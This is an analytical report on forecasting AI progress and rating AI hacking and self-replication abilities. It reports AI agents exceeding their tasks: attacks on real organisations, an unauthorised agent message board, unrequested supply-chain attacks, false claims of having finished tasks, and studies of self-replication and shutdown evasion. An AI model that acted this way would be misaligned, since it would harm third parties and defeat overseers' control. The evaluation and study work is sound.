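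### How forecasts of AI capability have fared

FRI's 2022 tournament gives the longest record. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and participants had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. All four results came from the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The same participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, which suggests that they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

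Later forecasts have been closer on some measures. In the table, the LEAP figures are expert medians, and the 2025 survey is the one Epoch AI reviewed.

| Measure | Forecast made in | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | LEAP, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% |
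| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% |

The first row is the most striking. *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a benchmark of programming-contest problems on which the best model at the time solved none of the hard ones. LEAP's experts expected the top score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but the result is weaker evidence that they underestimated the model's skill. A reader's comment on the article notes that the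 set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had almost reached the end-of-year forecast in the second row before the survey closed. The panel does revise its views: on a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.2 points in nine months and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

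The 421 people in the 2025 survey made their most accurate forecasts on benchmarks. Most of them had short careers in AI and expected very capable systems soon, so they don't represent experts in general. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three levels rose. These results are hard to read as forecasts of capability, because a company may raise a level as a precaution.

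Most of these errors were underestimates, but an assessor who raised every panel forecast by a fixed amount would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse. Comparing the panel with a simple trend is a better check. In FRI's tournament, individuals did not beat a program that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, but the pooled forecasts did not beat the trend either. If a panel and a trend disagree about an AI capability, the panel needs to explain why it expects the trend to change.

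A good record on short-term forecasts doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

An assessor can also ask AI systems for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But every rating of the example system is conditional, since it estimates what would happen if such a system existed and tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but by an unknown amount.

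### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, argues that it is often wrong to ask experts for a probability. Probability works well for randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, but most of the uncertainty in AI risk is ignorance, which is more like not knowing what is on the faces.

His example is a six-sided die with one starred face, two blank faces and three unseen faces. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6 (17%), because only one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 1 minus the weight of evidence against the claim. Two faces are known to have no star, so the plausibility is 4/6 (67%). The gap of 3/6 between belief and plausibility is ignorance.

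Lohn gives the probability of a star as 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces. This assumes that the unseen faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thinks each unseen face is equally likely to be starred or blank should say 42%. The main attraction of Belief and Plausibility is that they need no assumption about the unseen faces.

An expert can express the same information as a triplet, [C, N, I]: certain it is so, certain it is not, and ignorant. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn uses

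p = C / (C + N)

Very different triplets can then have the same probability. The concerned group's 25% fits [0.25, 0.75, 0], since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. It also fits [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], since 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25. An expert with the first triplet has all the relevant evidence and finds that three-quarters of it points against catastrophe, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

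The conversion formula is somewhat suspect when ignorance is this high. In the second triplet, only 0.4% of the weight determines the probability. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 49.9% instead of 25%. An analyst therefore has to choose how to treat what an expert doesn't know in order to get the expert's probability from a triplet.

Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptical group's probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. The groups would then agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree on the case against it. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, since the groups' stated reasons suggest that they also differed on the case for catastrophe. But nobody had asked them for anything beyond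 a probability, and he recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Combining experts who disagree

Evidence theory, the branch of mathematics that Belief and Plausibility come from, has its own ways of pooling. Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one expert's triplet by each part of the other's. If both parts support the claim, or one supports it and the other is ignorance, the product counts for the claim. The same applies to evidence against. If one part is for and the other against, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1:

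K = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

C = (C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂) / (1 − K)

N = (N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂) / (1 − K)

I = I₁I₂ / (1 − K)

Suppose two experts judge whether an AI system has some skill, and each gives three weights: for the claim, against it, and for ignorance. One answers [0.6, 0.1, 0.3] and the other [0.1, 0.6, 0.3]. The conflict between them is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. Before scaling, the combined weight for the claim is 0.06 + 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.27. The combined weight against it is also 0.27, and the weight for ignorance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Dividing each by 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 gives about [0.43, 0.43, 0.14].

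The two experts contradict each other and each reported 30% ignorance, yet ignorance in the combined triplet is only 14%. Most people would expect such disagreement to leave them less sure of what is known.

The rule does make sense for independent witnesses. Suppose one witness is 80% reliable and another 75% reliable, and they accuse different people of a murder that one person committed. They can't both be reliable, so a jury should discard that possibility and reason from the others. Each witness also brings new information, so ignorance ought to fall even if the evidence ends up balanced. AI experts are seldom independent in this way. They often read the same test reports, and when they disagree, it is probably because the reports don't settle the question.

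Dempster's rule can overstate confidence even when experts agree, if they rely on the same evidence. If two people read the same report and both answer [0.6, 0.1, 0.3], the rule raises Belief from 60% to 82% because it counts the report twice. The results can be stranger when experts strongly disagree. In a version of an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% certain that an intruder used a stolen password and 1% certain that it used a software flaw. Another is 99% certain that a bribed employee let it in and 1% certain of the software flaw. The rule assigns 100% certainty to the software flaw because it is the only explanation that both experts consider possible.

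Lohn acknowledges that such rules can give paradoxical results, and describes alternatives. Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance instead of discarding it. An analyst can also discount the experts before combining their judgements, by multiplying each expert's C and N by an estimate of that expert's reliability and assigning the rest to ignorance. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the square root of C₁ × C₂, does the same for N and I, and scales the results to add up to 1.

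| Method for [0.6, 0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] | Combined triplet | Belief to Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | [0.43, 0.43, 0.14] | 43–57% |
| Dempster's rule, each expert 50% reliable | [0.27, 0.27, 0.47] | 27–73% |
| Yager's rule | [0.27, 0.27, 0.46] | 27–73% |
| Logarithmic pooling | [0.31, 0.31, 0.38] | 31–69% |

All four methods give a probability of 50%, partly because the two experts' judgements are symmetrical, so the choice between methods affects only the stated ignorance. When experts lean the same way, the choice can change the probability too. In Lohn's example, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance. Dempster's rule treats their answers as independent evidence against catastrophe and combines them into 4.2%. Logarithmic pooling treats them as two readings of the same evidence and gives about 17%. Logarithmic pooling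 is usually safer for an AI panel because its members share so many sources.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who use probability for every kind of uncertainty, hold that a single probability is enough to make a choice. In the earlier example, precautions are worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so at 25% the developer should take them whether the evidence is plentiful or almost absent. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Belief is 0.1%, which is below the threshold, and Plausibility is 99.7%, which is far above it. A developer who has only those two figures still needs a rule for choosing between them. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but that policy would be based on a misunderstanding if readers mistook 99.7% for a probability.

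A single probability is not enough to decide whether to run another test first, because the decision depends on how far the result could change that probability. Bayesians can express this, and an expert's ignorance, without a third category by using a distribution over the system's success rate. One common method treats the expert's prior opinion as the results of imaginary trials. An expert whose opinion is worth one success in four trials expects a 25% success rate, and so does one whose opinion is worth 250 successes in 1,000. If the system then succeeds once, the estimate of the first expert, who is less certain, rises to 2/5, or 40%, while the second's rises to only 25.1%.

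It also suits claims that include a success rate. The chance that the true rate is 50% or higher is 12.5% under the first expert's distribution and almost zero under the second's.

Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. He has a point, since an expert with no data has to invent the number of imaginary trials. But the numbers in a triplet are just as invented. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are, like probability, "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be less accurate with them because they have had less practice. His case is mainly about communication, and there he can quote Judea Pearl, who often criticizes the theory but agrees that it offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

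### A triplet and a confidence level for the same claim

The claim that the example system's copies would finish at least half of a set of large software projects is rated 25% likely, with low confidence. An assessor could express this as the triplet [0.05, 0.15, 0.80]. If researchers had studied many similar projects and still arrived at 25%, the triplet might be [0.20, 0.60, 0.20].

| | Little evidence | More evidence |
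|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.05, 0.15, 0.80] | [0.20, 0.60, 0.20] |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Belief | 5% | 20% |
| Plausibility | 85% | 40% |
| Confidence level | Low | Moderate |
| Probability if 0.10 moves from ignorance to "certain it is so" | 50% | 33% |

The last row shows that the same new evidence moves the poorly supported rating three times as far as the well-supported one. "Low confidence" is meant to warn readers about this sensitivity.

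Under Lohn's formula, the triplet contains the same information as a probability p and an ignorance figure I, because C is p(1 − I) and N is (1 − p)(1 − I). A confidence level is roughly a three-grade version of the ignorance figure. It is less exact, but little is lost because nobody has measured the 80%. A confidence level can also be low because experts disagree, which a triplet combined by Dempster's rule may conceal.

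A single assessor needs only a probability and a confidence level with a stated reason. Triplets are more useful during an elicitation, when an organiser wants to know whether two experts disagree about the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it or how much anyone knows. Lohn's two extra questions are worth asking in either case, and the answers belong in the basis of the rating entry.

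## Rating the ability to hack

Of the example system's three capabilities, hacking has by far the most direct evidence. In 2026 AI models took over simulated company networks, and in tests that went wrong they broke into real organisations. An assessor has to separate what existing models already do from what a stronger system might add. A single rating for "hacking" would mix the two, so it helps to divide an intrusion into five claims:

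- Finding flaws: the system discovers weaknesses that the owner of the target doesn't know about.
- Exploiting them: it turns a weakness into access or control.
- Moving through a network: from one computer, it reaches the ones that matter.
- Staying unnoticed: it does this without anyone realising.
- Beating an active defender: it reaches its goal while people or software try to throw it out.

The last two are separate because a fast intruder may finish even after being detected, while a quiet one may fail as soon as defenders respond.

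Scores can differ widely between these skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, scores some of them separately. On short tasks, Astra always succeeded at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 94% and 85% of the time, respectively. At evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. The set has only 22 tasks, so the evasion figures depend on a few of them. Still, an overall score would have shown progress but hidden that evasion, which matters against a watchful target, had barely improved.

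### Finding and exploiting flaws

Irregular also gave Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. For example, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also broke into the process that runs a common browser's scripts, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer, so the same attack would not fully take over an ordinary browser.

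Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had classed as easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. These classes are predictions, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so the classes are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

In expert-led assessments at OpenAI, Astra took control of a computer through a hardened browser. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These results contributed to OpenAI's Critical designation. Irregular saw no successful attack on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings may be compatible, since neither company gives a measurable definition of "hardened" and the experts may have helped the model.

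Over two weeks, AISI's staff also used several models to search for flaws in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that they found a previously unknown error in its cloud settings that let attackers impersonate other users. Because people and models worked together, the result is better evidence of what models can do with people than of what they can do alone.

### Simulated networks

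AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack tests, to measure whether a model can combine these skills. The Last Ones, the range that takes a human expert about 20 hours, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

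The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. To solve the range, a model must gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and the designers left no deliberate route to it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

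| Range | Complete successes | What the range left out |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | Getting into the network, active defenders, defensive software, any penalty for setting off alarms |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | Getting into the network, active defenders |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none | People or AI responding to alarms, one standard Windows protection, the latest security updates, cloud services, real users |

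Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. So the results on The Last Ones alone don't prove that the newer Mythos Preview is better, although it also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this supports that view.

Zero Energy gives a much clearer result, but only for one network. If a system succeeds in all of 12 independent runs, the 95% lower bound on its success rate in further runs on the same network is 78%. A claim about companies in general depends on how many different networks the model has faced, which here is one. Even if Zero Energy were a random draw from all hardened networks, one success would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model can defeat at least 5% of them.

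The models also had an unintended advantage. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers' explanation that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login. Zero Energy is therefore evidence about what a model can do once inside, not about whether it can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test both starting positions in its next version.

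Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run. At that price, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results a minimum and thinks better software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

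Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. He said the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

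### The cyber trend

AISI also measures time horizons on shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth a year. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models against ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

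Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, but the tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the models comparable.

Even when time horizons grow smoothly, the success rate on a particular network can change suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but its successor solved it on every attempt. If one obstacle blocks the only practical route, every model fails until one can overcome it, and that model may then succeed every time. This may partly explain why a model solved the range so soon. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

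### Break-ins at real organisations

The most serious test incident of 2026 was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how its agents, which were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, probably carried out the attack on 11–13 July. METR's investigation, published the same month, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

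The incident resembles in scale a campaign by the example system, which has 1,000 copies that can exchange messages. It shows that a large group of existing agents can share information, leave a test environment and break into a real company without a person directing them. This was partly due to weak containment, since the agents should not have been able to communicate or reach outside systems. OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but neither those safeguards nor the weak containment makes the agents less skilled.

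Other laboratories had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

AISI had its own incident after telling agents to attack three connected simulated environments and giving them internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI counts 19 events in which agents went beyond the task, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes "sustained action against real people". AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, with live monitoring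 and tighter controls on internet access.

These incidents are weak evidence about success rates. Nobody has published how many outside systems the agents tried and failed to enter. An agent that strays from its task can also attack whichever system is easiest, whereas a rating claim is about a target that the assessor assigns.

Criminal attacks have the same limitation. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers used known weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. People were involved, so these cases don't show what AI can achieve alone.

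### When a test mixes skill and inclination

AISI tested Astra in September 2026. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the targets as simulated maintainers of open-source software. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and the simulation included no real maintainers who might have become suspicious.

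A run counted towards the 29.2% only if Astra started an attack and succeeded. Its success rate when it tried would be about 58% if it tried in half the runs, and about 29% if it tried in nearly all of them. The published figure is therefore a lower bound on its skill in that setting, and the rise from 6.3% could come from more skill, more willingness to attack, or both.

OpenAI measured willingness more directly by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is reassuring about Astra's willingness to attack in this setting, but not about its skill.

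### What nobody has tested

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the models can succeed against defenders who respond. The Astra models succeeded despite the automated protection on Zero Energy's computers, but nobody was there to act on a warning. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack in the first hour and cut off the affected computers might have stopped every run. It is unknown whether the model's activity would have been detectable that early.

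An experiment by a vendor, Alias Robotics, also supports this. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when the company's automated defender changed the network's settings during an attack, AI attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. The company builds such defences, so it has an interest in the result, but the wide range still suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the particular network and defender.

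| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws in widely used software and exploits them | Observed |
| Takes over a small, undefended network from inside | Observed repeatedly |
| Takes over a hardened network from inside while nobody responds | Observed on one network |
| Breaks into a real organisation | Observed, success rate unknown |
| Stays unnoticed by a capable security team | Inferred |
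| Takes over most well-defended companies from outside while a team responds | Inferred |

The observed claims may not be a lower bound for the example system, because Astra may exceed a skilled professional at some tasks. However, under the specification each copy equals a human professional, so the results of professional intrusion tests and the records of criminal groups apply to it fairly directly.

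### Ratings for ordinary and hardened targets

The hardened entry uses the earlier claim about 30-day campaigns against companies that install updates promptly, enforce strict logins and have a round-the-clock security team. The assessor has to choose a date for the defences before rating it, because companies will probably have better defensive AI by the time an AGI exists. Both entries assume products on sale in December 2026.

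The specification also rules out inside help. Read literally, this excludes tricking an employee into handing over a password, a common way to break into real companies. The system has to get in through technical weaknesses or passwords that have already leaked.

| Part | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the example system tries, it gains administrator control of a company's central login system within 30 days in at least 50% of campaigns, with the same resources and starting point as for hardened targets. The companies have 500 to 2,000 employees, take up to 90 days to install critical updates, require a second proof of identity only for email and remote access, and check security alerts only in office hours. | The 30-day campaign claim as first stated, with defences as of December 2026. |
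| Likelihood | 90% (very likely, 80–95%). | 50% (roughly even chance, 45–55%). |
| Confidence level | Moderate. | Low. |
| Basis | The assessor sees a 95% chance that the system can get into enough of the companies and, if so, a 95% chance that it can turn enough of those entries into control. Criminal groups much smaller than 360 people take over companies like these. The inferred premise is that the system can do so at the stated rate against assigned targets. | The assessor sees an 80% chance that the system can get into enough of the companies. If so, there is a 60% chance that it gains control of enough of them before the security team stops it. The product is 48%. No published AISI range includes a responding team. |
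| What would change it | Up: a current model, starting from the internet, takes over at least 15 of 20 replicas of such companies. Down: professional testers who may not deceive employees usually fail against such companies. | Up: a current model solves several networks like Zero Energy from outside while a human team responds. Down: security teams usually stop professional testers of the same skill, even when the testers have a month and a large staff. |

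Most of the 40-point difference comes from the security team. If the team had no effect, the second judgement for hardened targets would be 95% instead of 60%, and the rating would rise to 76%. The rest comes from faster updates and stricter logins, which leave fewer ways in.

The system's size should help it a great deal with getting in. With 720,000 working hours, the copies can study the products a company uses and rehearse on their own installations, where the company's security team can't see them. Once they are inside, though, more activity means more chances to set off an alarm, and copies with the same blind spots may all make the same detectable mistake. The 60% is therefore the judgement most worth testing. A range with a human security team on duty would test it more directly than another undefended network, however difficult.

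## Rating the ability to replicate

A system replicates when it gets a working copy of itself to run on computers that its developer and operator don't control. Starting another instance is not enough. The example system already runs as 1,000 copies, but they would all stop if the operator switched off its servers. A simple check is whether the new copy would keep running after that. A program built on OpenAI's o1 could set up a second copy of itself elsewhere, but both copies would still depend on OpenAI's servers. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives this dependence as the reason for testing only models whose weights anyone can download.

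Unauthorised copies inside a developer's own data centre don't meet this definition either. They are a separate danger, which METR assessed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The steps and RepliBench

AISI's 2025 benchmark *RepliBench* divides replication into four capabilities. The system has to obtain its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new computers, and keep the copy running while people try to regain control of it. The benchmark's 20 families of tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider, moving a set of weights past security measures, and passing the kind of identity check that banks require. AISI ran all of them in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

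AISI tested seven frontier models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. Each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts would score 50%.

Models did well when the task had a clear interface, such as ordering a suitable server or sending cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures had little to do with skill, because models sometimes claimed to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

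AISI argues that a model that can't do all these tasks probably can't replicate. That conclusion depends on each task being necessary for replication. A system that breaks into other people's computers doesn't have to pay for any, so failing an identity check may not stop it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, because the tasks are simplified and a real system would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. The models were best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a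 perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

### The "red line" claim

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that two AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. One ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers told each system to replicate itself as a running instance "on the local device" and then did not intervene. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine.

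To replicate, the systems worked out how their own software fitted together, sometimes over more than 30 steps, and wrote replacements for missing tools. In one failed trial, a system shut down the program running its own model.

However, the researchers had supplied most of what the system needed to replicate. The weights and the agent software were in the folder where the system started, and the machine had eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs), enough to run two copies at once. The new copy ran on the researchers' own machine, so by the definition used here the system had only started another instance. In an earlier trial, a system copied itself to a second machine, but the researchers had provided that one too. They also report that a system avoided shutdown by replicating, but code they had added detected the shutdown and instructed the system to replicate first.

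Pan and colleagues warned that people may soon lose control of AI systems, a much stronger claim than these trials can support. The trials tested an easy form of one of AISI's four capabilities, installing a copy. AISI tested frontier models on all four the next year and found that none could yet perform every component. In its follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group claimed the first end-to-end test. However, Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that this test gave the agent direct access to the target.

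In partial defence, the original paper says that its task was about as complex as the ones on which OpenAI and Google had reported failures, and it leaves systems that acquire their own resources to future work. If the tasks were comparable, the result is a good reason to doubt the companies' tests, because weaker models succeeded with slightly better agent software. But it doesn't show that those models could have escaped anyone's control.

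### Tests of 2026 models

Air and colleagues, most of them at the safety group Palisade Research, added a step that earlier tests had left out, breaking into the target computer. Their agents had to take over a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered questions.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
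|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also produced a working copy in 33% of its runs, though it refused more than half of the time.

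The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep on private servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B's weights instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures its ability to break in and install a model, not its ability to replicate itself. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

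The results also show why a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the full sequence. According to Air and colleagues, the best model in AISI's RepliBench tests was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about three months before Opus 4. Models of that generation could do most of the separate tasks at least occasionally, yet Opus 4 completed the full sequence in only 6% of runs against an easy target. A model starts fresh on each separate benchmark task, but in a full run its earlier mistakes carry over, and a long job can exhaust the amount of text it can take into account at once. Air and colleagues attribute many of the failures they saw to this limit and to interrupted transfers.

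As on the Zero Energy range, the overall rate jumped once a new model overcame one obstacle. Opus 4.5 got the copy's software running in 70% of attempts but got answers from it in only 16%. Opus 4.6, released three months later, raised those figures to 94% and 81%. An assessor who had extrapolated from the 6% and 16% of the two earlier models would probably have expected much slower progress.

Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results would look far less frightening with even moderate monitoring, since sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on networks where companies run AI models, which is a fair answer only for those networks.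 They acknowledge that their servers had no defensive layers and exposed login details in a way that real servers rarely do. The agents also knew which server to attack. On the open internet, they would first have to find a server that is reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck.

In October 2026, Anthropic published its own results, which Deccan Chronicle covered in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests, from which the company had removed some security steps. According to KSL's article of the same title, Anthropic also thinks that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. This would remove the hardware bottleneck for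 small models, but it matters little for the example system, because a model that fits on a smart oven is very unlikely to match a skilled professional. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems, and O'Reilly likewise notes that malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades.

While test results improved, developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects releases. An outside assessor therefore can't infer a model's ability to replicate from a developer's decision to release it.

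### Why one copy is not a lasting population

According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. An agent might be able to start one copy of itself but unable to do either for long. A population of copies can last only if it gains computers at least as fast as people take them away.

A simple model makes this condition exact. Suppose that each copy finds a suitable computers per day, succeeds in taking over a fraction s of them, and runs for L days before someone removes it. On average, it then produces

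R = a × s × L

new copies. The population tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

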